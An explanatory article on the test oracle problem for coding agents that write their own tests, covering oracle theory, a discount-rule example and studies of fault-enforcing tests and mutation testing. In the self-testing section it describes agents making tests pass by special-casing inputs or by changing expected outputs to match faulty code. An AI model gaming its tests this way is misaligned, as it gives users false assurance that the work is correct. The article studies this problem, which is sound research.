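# The test oracle problem when AI agents write their own tests

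## What is the test oracle problem?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output, which is what a correct program would produce. To test a square-root function, a programmer might choose the input 9, write down 3 as the expected output, and have the computer report a failure if the function returns anything else. Choosing inputs is easy to automate, and a machine can produce millions of them overnight. Knowing the correct output for each one is much harder. A *test oracle* is whatever decides if a program's output is correct for a given input, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting a reliable one.

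The problem is as old as software testing, but coding agents have given it a new form. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps. It can write a program, its tests and the expected outputs in one session, so a single misunderstanding of the request can cause errors in all three.

The survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In 1981 Howden defined the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, in a passage that the testing blog DevelopSense reprints. Howden's examples were tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and informal descriptions of the requirements. Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs that have no such oracle because they were "written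 in order to determine the answer in the first place". A simulation of next week's weather is one example. Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense illustrates this with the cosine, which always lies between -1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. An oracle that checks only this range is partial, because it would accept 0.3 even when that is the wrong answer.

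An oracle can pass incorrect behaviour or reject correct behaviour. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) defines an oracle as *sound* if the program is correct on every test that the oracle passes, and as *complete* if the oracle passes every test on which the program is correct. An oracle that accepts everything is complete but useless. An oracle that requires exactly 1⅓ is incomplete, because it rejects a program that prints 1.3334 even where four decimal places are enough. A test that rejects correct behaviour in this way is a *false oracle*. Most designers aim for completeness, and Staats and colleagues think that oracles in practice are rarely sound, for example because they check only some of a program's outputs.

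### Where the judgement comes from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by the source of the judgement. A *specified* oracle relies on a formal statement of what the program must do. For a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks only at its top end, one such statement is that adding an item when there is room and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged. A tool can check whether the running program satisfies this statement. If it doesn't, either the program or the statement may be wrong.

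A *derived* oracle is based on something else that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program. If yesterday's release charged $7 for a delivery, today's charges $8, and nobody meant to change the price, something has broken. An independently written program can also serve as the basis for an oracle. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the common practice of using a reference program to generate the expected results. A program that testers take to be correct for this purpose is called a *reference implementation*.

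Some judgements need no knowledge of the particular program. Crashes are nearly always faults, as are buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. A tool that detects them is an *implicit* oracle, and it lets testers run a program on random inputs and find faults without specifying expected outputs. Where nothing better is available, the oracle is *human*, such as a person who opens the generated invoice and decides whether it looks right. People bring expectations that nobody wrote down, but they are slow, and much of the research on human oracles is about giving them fewer and more readable cases to judge.

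Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived oracles, 76 with implicit oracles, and 56 with what to do without an automated oracle. They count ordinary written documentation as a source of derived oracles but warn that it is often partial and ambiguous, so in practice it had mostly been used by human testers. Coding agents now routinely turn a few sentences of English into expected outputs.

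### How a coding agent tests its own work

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and the agent repeats these until the task is complete. For a request to add a feature with tests, the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the request and the relevant files, and settles on an interpretation.
2. It writes the code.
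3. It writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
4. It runs the tests and reads the results.
5. If a test fails, it edits something and runs the tests again.
6. When nothing fails any more, it reports success.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that at each step in OpenAI's Codex, the model generates either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. The surrounding software carries out the tool call, adds the output to the model's prompt and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the turn, so the model itself decides whether the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* similarly describes the ordinary case, in which the agent edits the code, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works".

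Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to give the agent a check that returns a pass or a fail, so that the agent can keep working until the check passes. Without one, the agent can only go by whether the work looks done. This is good advice when someone else wrote the check, but a pass is less reassuring when the agent wrote it. A failing test shows that the code and the expected output disagree, but not which is wrong, and the agent can make the test pass by changing either one.

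### A discount that passes its tests

Suppose a shop asks an agent to implement one rule: "orders over $100 get 10% off". Order totals come in whole dollars, and the shop means exactly what the sentence says, so an order of $100 pays full price. The agent takes "over $100" to mean "at least $100" and writes:

```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

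It then writes three tests, with totals below, at and above the threshold. These are sensible inputs.

| Order total | Output the agent's test expects | Output of the program | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 200 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

All three tests pass and the agent reports success, but the program is wrong. For whole-dollar totals, the two readings of the rule differ only at $100. The agent tested that total but wrote the wrong expected price. By the definitions above, this test is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong price, $90, and rejects the correct one, $100.

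If a programmer later notices the mistake and corrects the condition to `total > 100`, the test of price(100) will fail. A test that passes on faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault is a *fault-enforcing test*. A person or agent who sees that failure then has a reason to put the fault back.

### What agreement between code and tests shows

Five letters help distinguish the pieces. Most come from *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a paper on checking software that agents produce.

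- R is the intent: what the shop actually wants.
- S is the specification: the written statement of what the program should do, here the sentence about orders over $100.
- S' is the agent's reading of S, here "at least $100".
- P is the program.
- T is the set of tests, each a pair of an input x and an oracle o, which in the simplest case is just the expected output.

P must satisfy S, and S must express R, given true assumptions about the world in which the program will run. In the discount example, S expresses R and the error first appears in S'. But the error could also be in S. Suppose the shop had wanted to include orders of exactly $100 but carelessly written "over". The agent's misreading would then, by luck, have produced the program the shop wanted, and a test faithful to S would have rejected it. Staats and colleagues use "specification" to mean the ideal, which is R here, and warn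 that the written requirements quite likely differ from it.

We can treat S and S' as functions that give a price for each total. The agent works out every expected output from its own reading, S', so o = S'(x) for every pair (x, o) in T. The program passes if P(x) = o for every pair, so a passing run establishes that P(x) = S'(x) for each tested x. The shop needs P(x) = S(x), which follows only if S'(x) = S(x), and the run never compares S' with S.

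Adding tests from the same source does not help. An agent that took "over" to mean "at least" could test every total from 0 to 1,000 and pass all 1,001 tests.

The same point in terms of probability shows how much a pass should change anyone's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent read the specification correctly, once the tests have passed, are

odds(S' = S | T passes) = odds(S' = S) × Pr(T passes | S' = S) / Pr(T passes | S' ≠ S).

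An agent that reads the sentence correctly writes `total > 100`, expects price(100) = 100, and passes its own test. An agent that misreads it writes `total >= 100`, expects price(100) = 90, and also passes. If both are equally careful, the fraction on the right is 1, so someone who thought beforehand that nine agents in ten would read the sentence correctly should still think so afterwards. If the shop itself supplies the test price(100) = 100, a program that follows the wrong reading fails, so the result shows which of the two readings the code follows.

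A passing run is still useful, because people and models make slips when they turn a reading into code, and T can catch those. Had the agent typed 0.09 for 0.9, price(200) would have returned 18 and the test would have failed. But a pass is evidence only that P matches S'. The argument also assumes that the agent uses one reading for both the code and the tests. An agent might interpret "over" one way while coding and another way while testing, and the mismatch would then expose the ambiguity, at least until the agent edited one side to match the other. How often this happens is an empirical question. If the agent ran P first and copied its output into the tests, they would pass automatically, and the pass would not be evidence even that P matches S'.

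### Three ways in which self-testing fails

The discount program is an example of a *shared misreading*, one wrong interpretation of the specification that appears in both the code and its tests. Sion and April class it as a common-mode failure, in which two artefacts built from the same interpretation go wrong on the same inputs. This can happen without carelessness or any attempt to cheat. The agent's tests sit in a separate file and are "external" to the program, to use Howden's word, but they come from the same reading of the specification as the program.

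Self-testing can also fail when the agent reads the requirement correctly. Suppose the agent understands "over", writes `total > 100`, and tests only totals of 50 and 200. The program is right and both tests pass, but neither checks a total of exactly $100. If somebody later changes `>` to `>=`, both tests will still pass. Sion and April, whose own experiment found only this kind of failure, note that the agent cannot easily find the gap by itself, because it already overlooked the boundary when it chose the inputs. More inputs do help here, as long as someone or something picks the right ones.

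An agent may also write code just to pass the tests. Sion and April argue that once a clean run ends the loop, the tests act as a reward, and that far more programs pass T than satisfy S. Suppose the shop supplies two correct tests, price(50) = 50 and price(200) = 180. A program that returns 180 for a total of 200 and leaves every other total unchanged passes both, but it overcharges every customer who spends more than $100, except those who spend exactly $200. This can happen even when the expected outputs are right and the agent fully understands the rule. The pressure to pass tests can begin in training. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* reported in 2025 that the company had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, on coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It listed running tests repeatedly until they pass among the model's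 abilities. An agent can get the tests to pass by fixing the program or by adding a special case for 200, and the test results are identical either way.

Testers had methods for dealing with weak tests and unknown correct outputs long before AI agents began writing tests. Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, and counts how many cause at least one test to fail. Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same input and looks for differences in their outputs. Metamorphic testing checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, such as eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 for a program that computes exponentials, even if nobody knows the correct value of either output.

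## Do an agent's tests repeat its mistakes?

An agent's tests often repeat its mistakes, for two reasons. A language model bases each new piece of text on everything already in its context, so a model that has just written a faulty program bases its tests partly on that program. Many test-generation tools also run each new test on the current code and discard the test if it fails, even when the code is at fault.

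Either of these is worse than the discount example, where the tests could at least have caught a typo. An agent that takes its expected outputs from the program will copy the typo's wrong output into the tests.

### How faulty code influences the tests

*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) gives an example of a test that repeats a bug. A function named `find_sum` should have added two numbers, but it returned `a + b + 1`. When Mathews and Nagappan asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for tests, it wrote one that passes only if `find_sum(1, 2)` returns 4. Copilot did not run the code when it generated tests, so it got the 4 from reading the function's body, even though the function's name implied 3.

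In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models write tests for short programming problems, and counted a test as accurate if it passed on a correct solution. When the prompt contained the task description and a correct program, 73.9% of the tests were accurate, compared with 47.1% when the program was incorrect. On 41 tasks from real Python projects, the tests caught 13.5% of the bugs if the model had seen the corrected code and 7.1% if it had seen the buggy code. Code that a model had written itself misled it less than other code did, which is more encouraging for agents that test their own work.

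Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models both to write and to judge assertions, the lines of a test that state what the result should be. Given the surrounding code and its documentation, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions when the code was right and 39% when it contained a planted fault. The three other models also rejected more correct assertions when the code was faulty. When the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with ones like `test0` and `var0`, accuracy fell by up to 15.4 percentage points, so the models probably inferred some of the intended behaviour from the names.

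Researchers nevertheless usually show the model the code. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% of the methods for generating oracles with language models put the program under test in the prompt, while 30% include a specification and 20% include documentation.

### Why an accepted test cannot reveal a fault

CoverAgent, one of the tools that Mathews and Nagappan examined, generates a few tests, discards any that fail on the current code, keeps the others if they run lines that no earlier test ran, and repeats. When a test fails, CoverUp, a similar tool, shows the model the failure and asks it to repair the test. Both tools include a test in the final suite only if it passes on the current code.

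Let P be a faulty program and C the corrected one, and take a test with input x and expected output o. The table shows the four possible cases, with names from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

| Result on P (faulty) | Result on C (corrected) | Name | Does the tool keep the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing | No |
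| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing | Yes |
| Passes | Passes | Weak | Yes |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | No |

A test reveals the fault only if it fails on P, so that P(x) ≠ o, but the tool keeps only tests that pass on P, where P(x) = o, so no test in the suite can reveal the fault. A better model does not help, because the tool applies this rule after the model has written the test.

There is a worse consequence. If o is an exact value, every accepted test has o = P(x), and it passes on C only if C(x) is the same. So wherever the two programs give different outputs, an accepted test has to be fault-enforcing. For the discount program, the only whole-dollar total where this happens is $100. The tool can test $50 and $200 harmlessly, but if it tests $100 it must expect $90. Better inputs therefore make it more likely that the suite will lock the fault in. (A looser check, such as one that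 only requires a positive price, could pass on both programs.)

Mathews and Nagappan ran the tools on 287 faulty programs that students had submitted for an introductory Python course. Of the test suites that CoverAgent kept, 60% passed on the student's program but failed on the reference implementation, as did 68% of CoverUp's and 4% of those from Copilot, which did no filtering. CoverAgent discarded 470 tests that would have revealed a fault, and CoverUp discarded 400. The researchers also tried both tools on an old bug in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. For more than three years, SymPy left the initial dot off the Morse code for the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

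The rule makes sense if the code is already right and the aim is to keep it that way. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) distinguish *hardening* tests, which guard against future breakage, from *catching* tests, which expose a fault in a change. A hardening test is supposed to pass when it is written, and it usually keeps passing. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) estimates that such tests would fail on about 1% of the code changes they are applied to. It is a mistake, however, to treat a passing hardening test as evidence that the current code is correct.

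A coding agent may not have a fixed rule of this kind, but it acts as if it did whenever it changes a test's expected output to match what the program produces. After that change, a test that might have revealed a fault no longer can.

### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied the code's influence on tests without applying the pass-only rule. The set-up let the model repair tests that didn't compile, but never removed or changed a test for failing on the program.

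They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three benchmarks of Python problems. HumanEval+ has 164 short problems, MBPP has 974 basic exercises, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks that often need external libraries. Every task has a description, a reference implementation and a set of tests.

To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model attempt every task ten times and ran the resulting programs against the benchmark's tests. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. For each task, they kept the remaining faulty program that failed the fewest tests. This left plausible programs that go wrong on a few inputs.

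In one condition of the main comparison, the conversation contained the request for code, the faulty program as the model's reply, and then a request for tests. In the other, the same model wrote tests in a new conversation, from the task description alone. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference implementation. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

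In another experiment, adding the program's code to the description in the prompt lowered detection by 9 to 18 points, depending on the model. Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. The models seem to have relied mostly on the code, whereas a careful human tester would compare it with the description to look for disagreements.

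Asking for more reasoning did not close the gap. Konstantinou and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons about the expected behaviour before writing the tests, and chain-of-verification, in which it answers questions about its draft and then corrects the draft. With the code in the prompt, chain-of-thought tests detected 9.5 to 25.8 points fewer faults than plain tests written from the description, and chain-of-verification tests detected 7.6 to 16.7 points fewer. Having the model summarise the code in English first was no better, which isn't very surprising, because an accurate summary of faulty code describes faulty behaviour.

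Neither the number of tests nor their code coverage seems to explain why the description-only tests did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 with chain-of-verification, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Coverage was similar too, with tests running about 95% of the program's lines or more in every condition except the one where the model saw only the code.

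The most informative control is fault triggering. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference implementation give different outputs for its input, whatever output the test expects. The description-only tests detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest of any condition. This suggests that tests written with the code in view often had an input that triggered the fault but the wrong expected output, like the discount agent's test at $100. The researchers did not check the expected outputs directly, but they also think the quality of the assertions is the most likely explanation.

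The researchers also used MBPP descriptions that earlier work had deliberately made vaguer. Tests written from these still detected more faults than tests written from the full descriptions plus the code, by 10.6 to 14.0 points on average.

Writing the tests from the description in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy improvement, at least for small functions and for models like these, most of which are small and inexpensive. If a stronger agent gets every program right, its tests have no mistake to repeat. But even when the model wrote the tests without seeing the faulty code, they caught only 25% of the faults. Some faults appear only on inputs that no test tried, and sometimes the model may have misread the description in the same way twice.

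### How long fault-enforcing tests survive

Charoosaei and colleagues used larger programs and restored the pass-only rule. They took 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) that developers had merged into three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. An automatic tool produced 60,780 *mutants*, copies of the code with one small fault each, such as a changed comparison or constant. The researchers discarded every mutant that the project's own tests caught, reasoning that nobody would have merged it. They also discarded a mutant if a model given both the original code and the mutant failed in eight attempts to write a test that told them apart.

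For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between them. It then had up to six turns to write a test that passed on the faulty code and ran the changed lines. It never saw the correct version. The results were as follows.

| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
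| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

By the argument above, there should be no fault-revealing tests. The table has a few because the researchers kept tests that were still failing after the six turns, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. Counting only the tests that passed on the faulty code raises the fault-enforcing share to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

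These rates vary considerably between pull requests. The 95% interval for SciPy's fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. One such fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that requires that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. A reviewer might reasonably check more closely any generated test that expects ordinary use of a function to fail.

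The researchers then followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and its fault-enforcing test, through later pull requests, putting the fault back into each new version of the code. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that had contained the fault. The generated tests came to detect the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas. Developers' tests later caught the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

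Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated how faults accumulate by adding faults from successive pull requests to the same codebase, up to 24 at a time. By the end, generated tests enforced between 83% and 92% of the faults. The projects' own tests individually caught at least 14% to 30%.

The long survival of these tests is not very surprising, because a wrong expected output stays in a test until someone edits it, and the simulation had no users reporting bugs or developers fixing them. It still suggests that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident. A tool planted the faults, so they did not come from the model's own misreading, and the rates of 8% to 17% measure how often the model copied a fault from the code. The rates come from a single model. A stronger model might detect more of the faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues think it might instead do worse by following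 the instruction to produce a passing test more faithfully. They advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the description of the change, and toolmakers to report a failing test as a possible fault in the code.

### How accurate are model-written oracles?

If the code is a poor source of expected outputs, a written requirement is the obvious alternative. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models requirements in plain English and no source code. They took ten real bugs from a Java library, worked out from each fix what the program should have done, and wrote that as a requirement. On average, the models' oracles agreed with the researchers' own in 66% of cases for the weakest model and 89% for the strongest. Agreement with the actual program ranged from 64% to 86%, and for four of the five models it was lower than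 agreement with the researchers' oracles. This is the better result, because an oracle should follow the requirement rather than the program. But with only ten bugs this is a pilot study, and a requirement written by someone who has seen the fix is probably clearer than most.

Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, tested ten open-weight models on 13,866 assertions that the developers of 135 Java projects had written since September 2024, too recently for the models to have seen them in training. The researchers removed each assertion and asked the models to supply it, given the rest of the test and the code that the test called. The best models matched the developer's text, in whole or in part, about 29% of the time.

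Text matching underestimates accuracy, because two assertions can check the same thing in different words. The researchers therefore examined 79 generated assertions from four projects by hand. They found that 32 did not compile, 8 were wrong and 39 were correct, so 83% of those that compiled were correct. The correct assertions caught nearly as many planted faults as the developers' own, with a mutation score of 43% against 45%. However, these were mostly finished projects with passing tests, so the code was presumably right in most cases, and a model that simply copied the code's behaviour would have been right too.

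Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that exposed it, removed the test's assertions, and had GPT-4o-mini and the older StarCoder generate replacements. A generated oracle counted as accurate if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code. The two models' oracles were accurate 41% of the time when the models saw only the rest of the test, 40% when they also saw the faulty method, and 54% when they saw the whole class containing that method.

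This may not contradict the finding that faulty code makes tests worse, because seeing more code also helped the models write valid Java. Only 49% of the oracles compiled when the model saw just the test, compared with 59% when it saw the method and 76% when it saw the class. If we divide accuracy by these rates, about 83% of the compiling oracles were accurate without the code, 68% with the method and 70% with the class. This comparison is rough, since the oracles that compiled without the code may have been for easier bugs. But it is consistent with the code helping the models write tests that compile while also making them more likely to expect the buggy output.

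### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose that 20% of an agent's programs are faulty, that its tests detect a share d of the faulty ones, and that correct programs always pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a program is faulty after it has passed is

Pr(faulty | pass) = 0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8).

Konstantinou and colleagues found a 14% detection rate for tests written after the code. If 20 of 100 programs are faulty, tests with that rate would catch 2.8 of them on average, leaving 17.2 faulty programs among the 97.2 that pass, or 17.7%. At the 25% rate for tests written from the description, 15 of the 95 programs that pass would be faulty, or 15.8%. Writing the tests without seeing the code nearly doubles the detection rate but lowers the chance that a passing program is faulty by only about two percentage points. To lower that chance to 5%, the tests would have to detect about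 79% of the faulty programs.

These detection rates are for faults that the researchers selected because they were hard to detect, so the 20% must mean the share of programs with such a fault. Tests catch cruder faults much more often. When Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random for problems from HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, the tests caught 75% of them, even though the model had the faulty program in its prompt. At that rate, a pass would reduce the chance of a fault from 20% to 5.9%. An agent's real mistakes will include some that are easy to detect and some that are hard, and the hard ones will make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain after a pass.

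Assuming that correct programs always pass has the opposite effect, making a pass look more informative than it is. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the models wrote entirely correct sets of tests for only about half of the HumanEval problems, even when they worked from the description alone. For the other half, a correct program would have failed at least one test. If correct programs fail as often as faulty ones, a pass gives no information about whether a program is correct. If they fail more often, a program that passes is more likely than average to be faulty. A false oracle can also do direct damage, because an agent may change a correct program until it passes.

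## What does mutation testing show about an agent's tests?

Mutation testing puts small, deliberate faults into copies of a program and measures how many of them the tests detect. An agent can do this by itself, and it is a good way to find missing inputs and loose checks. But it cannot show whether an expected output is right. If the original program is already faulty, a higher score can even mean that the tests are more likely to fail when someone corrects the fault.

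### How mutation testing works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program, and repair or remove any that fail.
2. Make a mutant by applying a *mutation operator*, a rule such as "replace `>=` with `>`" or "delete a statement", at one place in the program. Repeat this at other places and with other operators.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant *survives*.
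4. Examine the survivors, and add or strengthen tests to kill them.

The result is usually given as a mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An *equivalent mutant* has different code from the original program but gives the same output for every input, so no test can kill it. In the discount program, changing `total >= 100` to `total > 99` doesn't change the output if totals are always in whole dollars. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) notes that recognising equivalent mutants is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can get every case right. Some researchers leave them in, which lowers the score. This does no harm if the aim is to compare two sets of tests on the same mutants, but an agent told to reach 100% could waste a lot of time trying to kill them.

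The score also depends on how hard the mutants are to detect. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), language models wrote mutants for the 164 HumanEval problems. The existing tests caught between 68% and 87% of the mutants, depending on the model, when the models had no access to those tests. More mutants survived when the models had access to them. So a score of 80% might come from strong tests or from easy mutants.

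A much cruder change is to replace the whole program with a *stub*, a placeholder that accepts the same inputs but does no real work. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) counts a test as vacuous if it passes on both the original code and the stub. For example, a test that only checks that price(200) is a number would pass on a stub that always returns 0.

### Can small changes stand in for real faults?

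Mutation testing relies on two assumptions, which go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978). The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so most faults are small. The *coupling effect* is that tests that detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. If both hold, one-line changes to a program can show how well a set of tests would detect real mistakes.

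Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared sets of developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants are a fair substitute for real faults, adding that test should kill more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Better mutation operators might have helped with about another 10%, but the researchers saw no obvious operator that would help with the remaining 17%. More than half of those faults came from an incorrect algorithm, which is hard to imitate by changing one line.

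Even where the link exists, it can depend on very few mutants. When the added test ran no new statements, it killed only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. The study used 230,000 mutants, about 640 per fault, so a test suite could miss a real fault and score only about 0.3 percentage points lower.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests with automatic tools. The sets that detected a real fault generally killed more mutants than the sets that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. In four of the five programs, the mutation score was a better guide to fault detection than the share of statements the tests ran. But the researchers made their mutants from the fixed version of each program, and they kept only generated tests that passed on that version. Their evidence therefore covers only tests whose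 expected outputs were right, as far as anyone knew.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, running two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. When the models saw the fixed code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores also tended to detect more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Branch coverage, the share of outcomes at the code's decision points that the tests exercise, had the same correlation and takes much less computation to measure. Among sets of tests from the same model, the mutation score was only weakly related to bug detection. The mutation score therefore seems more useful for choosing a model than for judging a particular set of tests.

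Zhao and colleagues did not compute mutation scores for tests written from buggy code, because mutation testing starts with tests that pass, and this requirement would exclude "precisely the tests that expose the bug". An agent that has just written a program does not know whether the program is right, so keeping only the passing tests could exclude the ones that expose a bug there too.

### When the correct program is one of the mutants

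The discount program fits the competent programmer hypothesis because it is one character away from correct. The agent wrote `total >= 100` where the shop wanted `total > 100`, and its tests check that totals of $50, $100 and $200 give prices of $50, $90 and $180. The table shows the results for five mutants of the condition, first with these three tests and then with a fourth added, `price(99) = 99`.

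| Condition in the mutant | With three tests | With price(99) = 99 added |
|---|---|---|
| `total > 100` (the correct program) | Killed | Killed |
| `total >= 99` | Survives | Killed |
| `total < 100` | Killed | Killed |
| `total == 100` | Killed | Killed |
| `total > 99` (equivalent) | Survives | Survives |

The three tests kill three of the four non-equivalent mutants, for a score of 75%. The fourth, `total >= 99`, survives because the agent had not tested a total just below its threshold. The new test covers that case with a correct expected output and raises the score to 100%.

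The four tests kill every mutant that moves the threshold to a different whole-dollar amount, because a lower threshold would give a discount at $99 and a higher one would remove the discount at $100. But the mutant that starts the discount at $101 is the program the shop wants, so the agent can get a perfect mutation score only if its tests reject the correct program.

An agent that read the rule correctly could also score 100% by testing totals of $100 and $101, so the score does not show which reading the agent used.

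The reason is easy to see in the notation from earlier. A test with input x and expected output o kills a mutant m if m(x) ≠ o. All the tests pass on the agent's program P, so if they expect exact values, o = P(x). The tests therefore kill m exactly when

m(x) ≠ P(x) for at least one tested input x.

This condition does not involve the specification S. For tests with exact expected outputs, the score depends only on the program, the mutants and the choice of inputs. With looser checks, such as requiring a positive price, it also depends on how strict the checks are. Mutating the agent's own code therefore measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in what the program does, but not whether the original program was correct.

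Sensitivity is still useful. If an agent reads the rule correctly but tests only $50 and $200, the mutant `total >= 100` survives, which shows that a test at $100 is missing.

### Mutants of a trusted program

If a reference implementation exists, testers can mutate it instead of the agent's program. In the discount example, the reference uses `total > 100`. The agent's test at $100 fails on the reference, so a tester would discard that test as invalid. One mutant of the reference is `total >= 100`, which is the same as the agent's faulty program. It survives because none of the remaining tests uses a total of $100. Both the invalid test and the surviving mutant reveal the agent's misreading.

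Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing on a large scale in *TestSuiteBench*, a benchmark of 165 open-source command-line applications. Each application has a specification, a reference implementation, reference tests and, on average, 74 mutants. An algorithm first chose reference tests spread evenly across the specification. For each chosen test, a separate coding agent made a mutant by changing the program to break a required behaviour that the test checked. The researchers wanted narrow faults, so they dropped any mutant that the chosen test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests caught. Of the mutants they kept, 73% were caught by exactly one reference test.

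The agents had to write a complete set of tests from the specification alone. The researchers discarded every test that failed on the reference implementation, then counted how many mutants the remaining tests killed. In a separate task, the agents wrote the application from the same specification. The results below are in percent.

| Model | Mutants killed | Tests valid on the reference | Reference tests passed by its own implementation |
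|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

On average, 88% of the agents' tests were valid and the agents' implementations passed 82% of the reference tests, yet no agent's tests killed even 60% of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software that they cannot verify. The percentages are not directly comparable, because many reference tests check ordinary behaviour that any reasonable implementation gets right, whereas the researchers deliberately chose mutants that few tests catch. For the same reason, a score of 55% does not mean that the tests would miss 45% of real faults.

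The agents' main problem was that their tests left things out. When GPT-5.6 Sol could run the reference program while writing its tests, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could now look up the right output for any input it thought of, so it must have been missing inputs or checking outputs too loosely. It wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference sets contained. Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer and had the highest mutation score. Combining the tests of Opus, Sol and Gemini helped a little, killing 59% of the mutants, while Opus's tests alone killed 54% in the same comparison.

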